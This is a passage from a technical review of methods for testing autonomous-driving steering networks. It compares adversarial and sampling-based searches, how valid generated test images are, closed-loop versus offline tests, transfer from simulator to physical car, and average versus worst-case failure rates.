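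Both searches took place at noon under a clear sky. When Yang and colleagues changed the weather afterwards, the patterns lost some of their effect, but most still caused infractions. These are the infraction scores for five rectangles:

| Weather | Bayesian | GradOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 4.73 | 6.65 |
| Cloudy noon | 3.56 | 5.87 |
| Rainy noon | 3.81 | 5.26 |
| Clear sunset | 2.67 | 4.37 |

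Across the three new conditions and all six patterns, Bayesian optimisation did better only once, for a single coloured rectangle at sunset (3.36 against 3.12). However, the search did not vary the sun or the rain, which were changed only to test the finished patterns. The method suits flat figures on the road, but pasting can't easily vary the weather, because a lower sun changes every shadow in the recorded frames.

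### Driving through a learned copy of the scene

A more general substitute is a copy of the whole scene that a program learns from photographs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores a colour and a density for each point in space. To find the value of a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

pixel = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here c is the colour at a point, and the weight w depends on how dense that point is and how much lies in front of it. The derivative of the pixel with respect to c₁ is w₁. Density also varies continuously, so no perfectly sharp edges stop the gradient.

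Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, used this method to attack a steering network with nearly the same design as DAVE-2. They built a NeRF of a junction in CARLA from 1,800 images, placed two small cars and three fire hydrants in it, and adjusted their colours and positions to push the network's car away from its lane. The network drives through the NeRF scene, so a change in steering alters the later images. Their program propagates the gradient backwards through the whole drive.

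They gave the gradient search 50 steps and compared it with the best of 50 random sets of values. Then they put the same objects into CARLA. The scores are the car's total distance from the road centre, summed over the drive:

| Route | No attack | Random, in the copy | Gradient, in the copy | Random, in CARLA | Gradient, in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 1,132 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
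| Right | 1,315 | 2,084 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
| Left | 1,448 | 1,460 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |

The gradient search performed best on every route, but only 28% to 45% of the added deviation reappeared in CARLA. The rest presumably came from flaws in the learned scene. Anyone who searches a learned scene therefore has to reproduce the failures elsewhere, as SimFusion does with its two simulators.

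They also attacked a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track. When they inserted the gradient pattern into the live camera picture, the car's total deviation was 248, compared with 46 for a random pattern. When they showed the patterns on a real monitor beside the track, the deviations were 76 and 47, and the result for the gradient pattern varied greatly between runs. Colours on a monitor differ from those in the copy, which may explain much of the drop from 248 to 76.

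The random baseline is weak, though. One fire hydrant has about five million adjustable colour values, and setting them all at random produces something like coloured static. A search over a few easily described choices, such as painting the whole hydrant red, yellow or black, might have done much better. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues left out Bayesian optimisation because it can't handle so many parameters.

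The five million colour values define a pattern that stays fixed to the hydrant as the car moves, but nobody can interpret them as a cause of failure in the way a useful scene parameter allows. The objects' positions were the interpretable parameters in this experiment, but they were harder to optimise because the loss changed so unevenly with position that the search needed several starting points. Sun and Zhu (2024), in *Searching Realistic-Looking Adversarial Objects For Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to keep textures plausible by adding a realism score to the loss. This may make the hydrant look more ordinary, but it doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

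A newer method, Gaussian splatting, replaces the continuous field with a large collection of soft coloured blobs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the scene as a list of positions, shapes and colours, which makes it easier to edit. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the background and each vehicle are separate sets of blobs, so a program can place vehicles freely and add matching shadows. These placements are good scene parameters. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses gradients to change the blobs themselves, which gives far more freedom but again produces parameters that nobody can interpret. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses interactive splatted scenes to test end-to-end driving.

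UNDREAM pairs Unreal Engine, a realistic simulator that provides no gradients, with Mitsuba, a renderer that does. Unreal Engine renders the scene, and the network's backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. Mitsuba, which holds a matching copy of the camera and the object under attack, then uses the chain rule to convert these into gradients for the object's texture. In a demonstration on image recognition, the method cut classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5% and a standard detection score from 100% to 6.9%. Such large drops are not surprising, because Phute and colleagues set no limit on how much the texture could change. They did not test steering. The method could be useful for objects beside the road, but as described it gives no gradient for fog or the height of the sun.

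### Where sampling found more failures

The clearest evidence against gradients involves only three parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% horizontally and vertically. They made these changes differentiable and compared three ways of searching for an error:

- a gradient search of 200 steps from a random starting point
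- ten random settings, of which they kept the worst
- a grid of 775 settings (31 rotations and 5 shifts in each direction)

The table shows how many images standard networks still classified correctly, so a lower number means a better search. The three datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
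|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random setting. This is strikingly bad, because even a poor uphill search should improve on its starting point. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search works best for these alterations. It also found that a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly further.

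Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. For digits, they found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow. The rotations that fooled a network often formed several separate bands, with correct answers in between. Gradient attacks on individual pixels rarely have this trouble, probably because the loss must fall in every direction around a peak, which is much less likely with thousands of parameters than with three.

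Jain and colleagues got a similar result with a differentiable renderer. They rendered objects such as buses and skateboards, changed the camera angle and the objects' shapes by gradient, and tested two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For comparison they sampled camera angles over a wide range of 43 degrees either way and a narrow range of 17 degrees. The numbers are again accuracies:

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
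|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient, looking for the smallest harmful change | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Gradient, fixed steps | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient, steps in proportion to the slope | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Random, wide range | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, wide range | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Random, narrow range | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Halton, narrow range | 75.7% | 79.3% |

Over the wide range, Halton sampling degraded both networks more than any gradient attack did. The paper's text ranks a gradient attack first on ResNet-50, which contradicts its own figures. Halton sampling probably also needed less computation. It tried five angles per image and kept the most harmful, which Jain and colleagues consider inefficient, but each gradient attack took five steps too, with a backward pass at every step.

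The narrow-range comparison, in which the gradient attacks look better, gives them an advantage. If their step sizes are in radians, like the sampling ranges, five fixed steps could turn the camera by 43 degrees on VGG-16 and 129 degrees on ResNet-50, while the narrow samplers were limited to 17 degrees. A fair test would hold every method to the same limit. The gap between random and Halton sampling over the wide range is hard to explain, since five evenly spread angles shouldn't do so much better than five random ones. The samplers may have differed in some other way.

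### Dimension, smoothness and range

The number of parameters explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Engstrom and colleagues could cover three parameters with 775 quick runs of a network, but five settings for each of GradOpt's 35 parameters would make about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations. For driving, the two kinds of search performed similarly at four to seven parameters, and GradOpt did better from 14 onwards. The number at which GradOpt starts to do better will differ from task to task and also depends on how long each test takes, because even 775 drives of 30 seconds take six and a half hours.

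A large search is also worthwhile only if the parameters interact. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues changed cars in synthetic street scenes and tested a detector that scored 99.4% precision on the unaltered scenes. Changing the cars' position, rotation or shape alone never lowered the score below 98%, but changing position and rotation together lowered it to 82%, and adding shape lowered it to 66%.

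How smoothly the image changes with each parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. Changing a colour usually alters the image gradually, so the gradient remains useful over several steps. Moving an object can suddenly hide or reveal a lane marking, and a gradient calculated just before that moment can't be used to predict the change.

A wide parameter range makes this worse. If a gradient search for TaxiNet's failures had started at 10 am, 500 metres along the runway, nothing in the image would have guided it towards the crossing almost a kilometre further on or towards the afternoon shadow. Samplers found both because they tried the whole range. For a few readable parameters such as fog, sun height and time of day, it therefore makes sense to sample first and use gradients, if at all, to refine the worst cases. Starting a gradient search from several points gives some of the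 same protection, which is why GradOpt used four.

The movements of other cars are an unusual case because they involve many parameters that people can still interpret. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the steering and acceleration of the surrounding cars at every time step to cause a collision. Three cars over 50 time steps would give 300 parameters. The gradient is only approximate, because it passes through a simple model of how cars move and ignores how their movements change what the tested car's cameras record. Even so, the search produced collisions with a 20% higher success rate than searches without gradients.

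For one driving system, Hanselmann and colleagues also calculated the full gradient, including the path through the renderer and the network. This gave worse results within the same computing budget because each step took much longer. Leaving out that path works because moving another car directly changes its distance from the tested car. Fog affects a steering network only through the image, so a search over fog cannot leave out the renderer in the same way.

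## Which test failures would happen on a road

Either kind of search produces an image or a scene in which the network's steering breaks some rule. This failure is a danger on the road only if a camera could record such an image and the wrong steering would take the car out of its lane.

### Valid images and unchanged answers

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge images from five programs that search for errors. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's labels. A picture of a car is therefore not a valid test for a network that labels animals. An image can be valid without being realistic, since a digitally altered photograph of a dog can look absurd and still clearly show a dog.

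A valid image can still be a bad test if the alteration changes the right answer. If a program turns a 5 into a convincing 6 and the network labels it a 6, the network is right and the reported error is false.

Of the five programs, DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus represents a digit by the control points of its outline and moves those points, so it is the closest of the five to a search over scene parameters.

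Riccio and Tonella collected 100 misclassified images from each program for handwritten digits, 100 for photographed house numbers and 20 for larger photographs. Every search was meant to produce images of a 5 or a pizza. Two people judged each image, 220 people in all, and the results leave out images on which the two disagreed about validity. "Same label" in the table is the share of valid images that still showed the original digit or object:

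| Program | Handwritten: valid | Same label | House numbers: valid | Same label | Photographs: valid | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

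For house numbers, only about 8% of Sinvad's images and 5% of DeepJanus's were valid and still showed a 5, so more than nine in ten of the errors these two programs found were not real errors. These photographs are small and blurred, though, and people disagreed about whether roughly a quarter to a third of them were valid.

DeepJanus did well on handwritten digits and very badly on house numbers because its outlines produce plain black-and-white shapes. Tests with readable parameters can still be unfair if the program that turns those parameters into images is too crude.

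Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network to compress and rebuild an image, and rejects the image if the rebuilt copy is poor, which suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Overall, the checks agreed with people 78% of the time, but on DeepXplore's handwritten digits they mostly disagreed. Of the 75 digit images that people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60, and both checks accepted all 18 that people rejected. DeepXplore had often lightened the background, which is always black in the training images. Such a check measures how unfamiliar an image is, so in steering tests it may reject images with the unusual lighting that a tester most wants to try.

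The study did not cover driving. For a steering network, the equivalent questions are whether a driver could tell from the image how to steer, and whether the correct steering angle is unchanged. Baresi and colleagues come closest to answering the second with their diffusion-model tests, because people compared the road before and after the alteration.

### A fog formula that matched the picture but not the steering

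An altered image can look right to a person and still be a poor substitute for the real condition. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to produce fog with Koschmieder's formula, which weakens the light from an object with distance and adds light scattered by the fog:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × e^(−βd) + g × (1 − e^(−βd)).

Here d is the distance to the object, β the density of the fog and g its brightness. With β = 0.02 per metre, a pixel showing an object 50 metres away combines 37% of the object's brightness with 63% of the fog's.

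In the part of the image showing the road, the formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in CARLA's rendered fog (R² = 0.848). But the steering changed far more in the formula's fog than in the rendered fog. Ghalan and colleagues don't state how much more. Formulas for night failed in the same way, and the team used rendered images instead.

This is probably because R² weights every pixel equally, while the steering depends heavily on a few. A formula can get nearly all the asphalt right and still make the lane markings too faint. A tester replacing one kind of fog with another should therefore compare the network's steering on both, as Ghalan and colleagues did, as well as the pictures.

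This is a reason to be cautious about DeepTest's fog, which came from an image editor. But Ghalan and colleagues compared their formula with a simulator, not with real fog, so either the formula or the simulator could be closer to real fog. They considered photographs of the same place in clear and bad weather, but these came from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene differed too. They also left out rain because CARLA draws it with random changes over time, which two images cannot represent.

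### Pixels, filters and simulated scenes

Riccio and Tonella consider pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, since such patterns rarely occur unless a camera malfunctions. This is true of the patterned rectangle in DeepXplore, but DeepXplore also darkens images uniformly, which resembles an ordinary change in exposure. Whether a failure could happen on a road therefore depends more on which changes the search may make than on whether it works on pixels.

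An image filter usually works on a flat picture, without information about distances or which surfaces the sun would reach. A simulator has this information and lets the tester exclude impossible scenes in advance.

Excluding implausible scenes is harder. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool built on CARLA that looks for near misses in drives that ended safely. It reruns the few seconds around each near miss with a small change, either replacing a nearby car with another model or giving the closest vehicle a different steering angle. The reasoning is that a failure close to an ordinary drive is more believable than one from an arbitrary scene.

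Naziri and Stocco call the results valid and realistic by design because every change stays within CARLA's limits. But those limits allow the new steering angle to be anything from full left to full right, and drivers rarely turn the wheel that far. Their program also has to check for simulator faults, such as invisible objects on the road that a newly placed car may hit.

A network trained on photographs may perform differently on simulated images, even when the scene is plausible. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, tested this with three Udacity contest entries, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The team generated 100 drives in the simulator PreScan and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity recordings with similar steering. They compared each network's average error on the simulated and recorded images. The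 errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees for about 96% of the pairs with Autumn and Komanda, but only 66% with Chauffeur.

They concluded that simulated images can stand in for real ones. But a limit of 2.5 degrees is generous, because the networks' average errors on the real test images were only 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. They also matched the pairs by steering angle, so the two roads in a pair could look quite different. In every pair where Chauffeur exceeded the limit, it did worse on the simulated image, so testing it in a simulator would produce some false alarms.

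### From a wrong angle to a lane departure

The limit of 0.84 degrees that Ghalan and colleagues use for their simulated car comes from the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. When the front wheel points δ radians away from straight ahead, the car turns at a rate of

(v / L) × tan δ ≈ vδ / L radians per second,

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. A constant steering error Δδ therefore makes the car's heading drift steadily. After t seconds the heading is wrong by vtΔδ/L. The car moves sideways at its speed times this angle, or v²tΔδ/L. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

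y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Setting y to the lane margin of 0.668 m and solving for the error gives

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians,

which is 0.84 degrees. CARLA expresses steering as a fraction of the car's maximum, here 70 degrees, so the limit is 0.0120 of full steering.

Because the car's sideways drift grows with the square of T, a small lasting error can be worse than a large brief one. A steady error of 1 degree moves this car 0.79 m sideways in 1.85 seconds, which takes it out of the lane. The network steers five times a second, so an error in a single frame lasts 0.2 seconds. If one frame is wrong by 3 degrees to the left and the next by 3 degrees to the right, the car ends up about 6 cm to the side, pointing straight ahead again.

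A single wrong frame is more dangerous if nothing corrects it. After one error of 3 degrees, the car would continue at a slight angle to the lane and drift 0.49 m in the same 1.85 seconds. An error of about 4.1 degrees would use up the margin. In practice, the next images show the lane from a different position, and a well-trained network steers back.

The same self-correction limits the effect of a steady error. If a network steers 1 degree back towards the centre for every half metre the car is off centre, a constant error of 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.42 m from the centre. There the correction cancels the error, and the car stays in its lane. If the network corrected half as strongly, the car would settle 0.84 m from the centre, far enough to leave the lane.

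The limit of 0.84 degrees therefore depends on the networks as well as the road and the car. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to laps on a simulated highway, so it includes how well their networks recover, and they used the same value on a second road. On the highway, none of their verdicts would change within a 1.7-fold range of T. This corresponds to an almost threefold range in the limit, which depends on T squared.

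They compare this limit with the average steering change over a whole lap, counting left and right as opposite signs. Averaging cancels brief errors that reverse, but it also cancels lasting errors in opposite directions at different places. A network could drift left in one bend and right in another and still have an average near zero. That may be why one of their networks left its lane on every lap in both full-strength fog and low sun, although its average change stayed within the limit.

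A pattern designed only for the normal drive may not push a car off the road, because it may stop working once the car has moved left, and the network then steers back. To overcome this self-correction, Yang and colleagues designed GradOpt to search for a pattern that works on both the normal drive and one nudged to the left. GradOpt then repeats the search with a drive nudged to the right and keeps the stronger pattern.

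With five rectangles, the two extra drives raised the average deviation only from 1.23 to 1.33 but raised the infraction score from 4.17 to 6.65. Adding two or four more drives brought no consistent gain. Random nudges instead of separate left and right ones gave an infraction score of 5.83, so pushing against the correction in one consistent direction seems to help.

### Recorded images against closed-loop tests

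If errors accumulate and networks correct themselves, a test on recorded images may give a different result from a test in which the network drives. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two on 90 simulated scenes, with the same three networks and conditions that included rain, snow and fog. In one test, each network received images from a drive along the correct path, and failed if its average error reached 2.5 degrees. In the other, the network steered the car, and failed if the car went about one metre or more from the lane centre.

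| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Failed only when driving | Failed only on recorded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

Tests on recorded images and closed-loop tests disagreed on 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenes. The recorded images revealed only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures. An error on recorded images almost always meant a closed-loop failure, but the networks failed 83% of the closed-loop tests overall, so such an error is less informative than it seems.

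In one scene, the steering error on every image stayed below 1 degree, but the car still went more than 1.5 m off centre. This roughly matches the bicycle model, in which a steady error of 1 degree at 30 km/h moves a car with three metres between its axles about 1.5 m sideways in 2.7 seconds.

By the same calculation, the limit of 2.5 degrees looks much too loose. Ul Haq and colleagues meant it to be the steering error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. A constant steering error keeps turning the car, so the bicycle model gives a limit of only about 0.7 degrees at the front wheels. The 2.5-degree limit would be correct for a car that travels in a straight line, 2.5 degrees off the direction of the road, since 22.5 m × sin 2.5° is about 1 m. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures. The team notes that 1.25 degrees would change the counts but not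 the conclusion, though even that is nearly twice the bicycle model's limit.

They also looked for conditions under which the faster test is good enough, such as straight roads or a particular type of weather. Skipping closed-loop simulation in those conditions would save a lot of time, because one simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests in more than 71% of cases.

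In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that an average over a whole drive hides the errors that matter. For example, a network that is wrong by 5 degrees for 3 seconds and by 0.5 degrees for the other 27 seconds of a drive has an average error of 0.95 degrees, well below the limit. They also pointed out that the network and the reference driver take different paths, so they see different images just when things start to go wrong.

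They tested Autumn and Chauffeur on a small radio-controlled car and on a simulated copy of it. They used 72 laps in which altered camera images had made the car leave the track and four clean laps without a failure. For each failed lap, they examined only the 63 images from the last 3 seconds before the car left the track. As the correct steering angle for each image, they used the human driver's angle from the most similar training image of the same part of the track. By this measure, the two kinds of test mostly agreed, with few missed failures and few false alarms.

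The two studies are compatible, because averaging over the whole drive dilutes errors that are visible in individual images. But the method of Stocco and colleagues can't replace closed-loop testing, because a tester has to let the car drive and fail before knowing which 3 seconds to examine. Some of the large errors in those seconds may also result from the failure rather than cause it, since a car near the edge of the track records images that were rare in training.

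*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also started with full simulated drives, recorded the messages between software modules, and then used them to test the planning module alone. These tests detected the same 658 collisions as the full drives and cut the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. Testing a single component is therefore useful for studying known failures, but it is a poor way to find new ones.

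### From a simulator to a physical car

The results of closed-loop tests still depend on the simulator. *SimFusion*'s simple and detailed simulators gave different results for many scenes, and even two detailed ones can differ. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a pedestrian-detection system in a second commercial simulator, and later work describes the agreement between the two as low.

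The most detailed comparison with a physical car for steering networks is by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!* They used a car at one sixteenth of full size on an 11-metre track and built a simulated copy of both. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each setting and made sure that every network could drive 50 clean laps. Then they altered the camera images in 19 ways, including blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. That made 95 laps per network in each setting:

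| Network | Laps without failure, simulated | Laps without failure, physical | Left the track for good, simulated | Left the track for good, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 | 41 | 57 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 | 46 | 66 |
| Epoch | 18 | 23 | 65 | 68 |

Overall, the cars failed on 69% of the simulated laps and 72% of the physical ones. But after leaving the track, the simulated car recovered and finished the lap in 45 of 197 cases, while the physical car did so in only 15 of 206.

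Even when the totals are similar, individual tests can also have different results in the simulator and on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by how badly and how early the car failed. The score was the same in both settings for 165 of the 285 alterations, worse on the physical car for 76 and worse in the simulator for 44. For two networks, the simulator results for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation transferred especially badly to the physical car. DAVE-2 handled 7 of 15 such changes in the simulator but 1 on the physical car, and Chauffeur handled 6 in the simulator and 1 on the physical car.

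Stocco and colleagues also tested adversarial patterns, calculated from each network's weights to force the steering left or right. These caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones, and no pattern caused more failures on the physical car than in the simulator. Chauffeur failed on 8 of its 12 laps in the simulator but on none with the physical car. The team suggests that natural variation and noise in real images disrupt these finely calculated patterns. If so, a gradient search in a simulator overstates the danger, while tests with ordinary disturbances may understate it.

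Even on the physical car, software made both kinds of alteration to the camera image before the network received it. The experiment therefore shows how real images, motors and delays affect a failure, but not whether real fog or a printed pattern would have caused it.

It gives another reason not to rely on steering angles alone. On clean laps, the distributions of steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed, and the physical car took a more jagged path. Its position is only an estimate from its camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide.

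Of 86 alterations that the simulated car had handled, 25 made the physical car fail. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict these failures by running each network many times on the same image with random neurons switched off. If its outputs varied widely, they counted the network as uncertain. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the tests on the physical car would have saved about 13 hours and caught 21 of the 25 failures.

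*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested failures from Scenic and VerifAI on a track with a full-size car. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses a laser scanner as well as cameras. As the car turned right at a junction, a pedestrian began to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The three scene parameters were when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. A test was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

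About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose two of these and five safe ones, and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a moving platform:

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe (5 tests) | 15 | 1 |

Choosing tests at random would have been a very inefficient way to find these failures, because setting up the track took eight people half a day and about 25 runs took the other half. The simulator was much less reliable for predicting a particular run than for choosing tests. In the one unsafe run of a supposedly safe test, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in the simulator. Five track runs of another test gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start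 the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe runs to find their causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four it kept switching between yielding and going first. Only one of the six failures therefore began with a detection error, so the good match between simulator and track is mostly evidence about planning. A steering network's failure in fog or low sun depends entirely on the camera image, and the results from the small car suggest that such failures transfer less reliably.

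## Average and worst-case failure rates

Even when every reported failure is genuine, two networks with the same 2% failure rate can fail in very different ways. One may fail occasionally on every stretch of road, while the other fails on a few stretches in any weather. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know how the failures are spread over the seed images.

### Three rates from one set of tests

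Let x be a seed image and θ an alteration of it, such as a particular density of fog. V(x, θ) is 1 if the oracle reports a failure on the altered image and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester draws alterations at random from a stated distribution, each seed has its own failure probability,

pₓ = P(V(x, θ) = 1).

Three rates follow from this:

- The average failure rate is the mean of pₓ over all seeds.
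- The worst-case failure rate is the share of seeds for which V(x, θ) = 1 for at least one allowed θ.
- The k-draw failure rate is the share of seeds that, on average, fail at least once in k independent draws. It equals the mean of 1 − (1 − pₓ)ᵏ, because a seed passes one draw with probability 1 − pₓ and all k draws with probability (1 − pₓ)ᵏ.

With a single draw per seed, the k-draw rate equals the average rate. As k grows, it rises towards the worst-case rate, but very slowly if harmful alterations are rare.

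Suppose network A fails on 2% of the alterations of every seed, while network B fails on all alterations of 2% of the seeds and on no alterations of the other seeds.

| Failure rate | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 2% |
| At least one failure in 10 draws | 18% | 2% |
| At least one failure in 100 draws | 87% | 2% |
| Worst case | 100% | 2% |

The average rate therefore sets only a lower limit on the worst-case rate. The two networks also need different repairs. Network B's engineers can examine the few seeds that fail, which may all show sharp bends, and collect more recordings like them. Network A has no special seeds to examine, and an attacker who can choose the alteration will succeed on every image.

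### What a test report should contain

A tester can distinguish these networks by recording failures per seed. With 1,000 seeds and 10 draws for each, both networks fail about 200 of the 10,000 tests. Network A's failures come from about 183 seeds, of which 167 fail once, 15 twice and one three times. Network B's come from 20 seeds that fail all ten times. Even two draws per seed are enough to tell the networks apart, because both draws fail for about 20 seeds with network B but usually for none with network A.

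Without failure counts for each seed, the average rate gives only wide limits on the worst-case rate. If a grid has m equally weighted settings, any seed that fails does so on at least 1/m of them, so the worst-case rate over the grid is at most m times the average. For DeepTest's 70 simple settings, an average rate of 1% could mean a worst-case rate anywhere from 1% to 70%. Valle and colleagues' robot-arm tests used five altered versions of each run, so the 2,300 violations at the loosest threshold could have come from anywhere between 460 and all 1,864 of the original runs.

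The number of draws matters too. A report that counts every seed with at least one failure will give a higher rate for ten draws than for two, so two networks are comparable on this measure only if they had equal numbers of draws.

The range and distribution of the alterations affect the two rates differently. In the earlier example of the network that fails only on darkenings between 42 and 47, doubling the range of 0 to 100 halves the average failure rate from 5% to 2.5% if the network handles the added darkenings, but leaves the worst-case rate unchanged. If the network fails on a few of the added darkenings for other seeds, the worst-case rate can rise while the average falls. Ending the range at 40 lowers both rates to zero.

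The rotation and shift experiments of Engstrom and colleagues on image classifiers show where real networks lie between A and B. The table turns their accuracies into error rates and adds the ten-draw rate that would result if every image had the same failure probability, as in network A:

| Error rate | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random setting | 6% | 39% | 37% |
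| Ten settings, if all images were alike | 45% | 99% | 99% |
| Ten settings, measured | 27% | 80% | 52% |
| Grid | 74% | 97% | 69% |

In every column, the measured ten-draw rate is well below the rate for identical images, so the errors cluster on certain images. The clustering is strongest for the larger photographs, probably because the network already misclassified 24% of them unaltered. The digits are closest to network A. Testing one random setting per digit would have given a 6% error rate, although about three quarters of the digits have a setting that causes an error.

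None of these rates measures whether failures are concentrated on the same alterations, which matters for a car. Network A might fail on the same 2% of alterations for every seed, for example at one height of the sun, or on a different 2% for each. In the first case, a car driving at that hour would steer wrongly on image after image and leave the lane. In the second, about one image in fifty would cause an error at any hour, and the network would usually correct it on the next images. A tester can tell these cases apart by also counting the failures per alteration.

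### What metamorphic tests estimate

A metamorphic relation doesn't determine whether a test finds typical or worst-case failures, because the relation is only an oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) define the relation separately from the transformation that produces the altered input, and they allow any transformation whose results meet the relation's condition on the inputs.

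A tester can therefore combine the same fog relation with one fog image per seed, a hundred random ones, or a search for the most harmful one. The way of choosing the images decides what the resulting number means:

| How the tester chooses alterations | Example | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed alteration per seed | DeepRoad's snow and rain | The failure rate for that one alteration |
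| Fixed grid | DeepTest's seven simple alterations | The average over the grid, or the worst case over the grid if the tester counts failing seeds |
| Random draws from a stated range | TaxiNet's first 4,000 runs | The average rate for that distribution |
| Coverage-guided | DeepTest's combined alterations | Neither rate, since it favours images with unusual neuron activity |
| Disagreement-seeking | DeepXplore | A lower limit on the share of seeds with at least one disagreement |
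| Violation-maximising | CoCoMEGA (described below), GradOpt | Severe single failures, and a lower limit on the worst-case rate if the search treats each seed separately |

TaxiNet and GradOpt used requirements on the drive instead of a metamorphic relation, but the distinction between average and worst-case rates applies to them too. DeepTest's grid could have given both rates if Tian and colleagues had published the number of images and the failures per seed. DeepXplore's figures of 86% to 97% are closer to a worst-case rate than to an average.

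Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on language models, using 36 relations, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, and about 60% were real faults. If that sample is representative, the average rate of real faults is nearer 11%. Neither rate measures how many of the original texts could be reworded to make a model fail.

When the results of earlier tests guide the choice of later ones, the share of failed tests depends on both the search and the driver. For example, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* used three set-ups to test the same rule-based driver in a simple simulator, with errors added to the driver's information about the road to imitate fog, rain or darkness. The first set-up only generated scenes. The second added a metamorphic check, which compared each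 drive with and without those errors. The third, the full system, also used the results of this check to choose which kinds of scene to try next.

| Failures per 100 scenes | Motorway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Scene generator only | 12 | 38 |
| With metamorphic check | 14 | 58 |
| With check and feedback | 52 | 52 |

On the motorway, feedback nearly quadrupled the number of failures found, although the driver was no worse. In the roundabout it didn't help, perhaps because failures there were already so common that a search had little to add. Each set-up ran for only 50 rounds in each setting. If a round tested one scene, the difference between 58% and 52% is only three scenes and could easily be chance.

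### Searching for the largest violation

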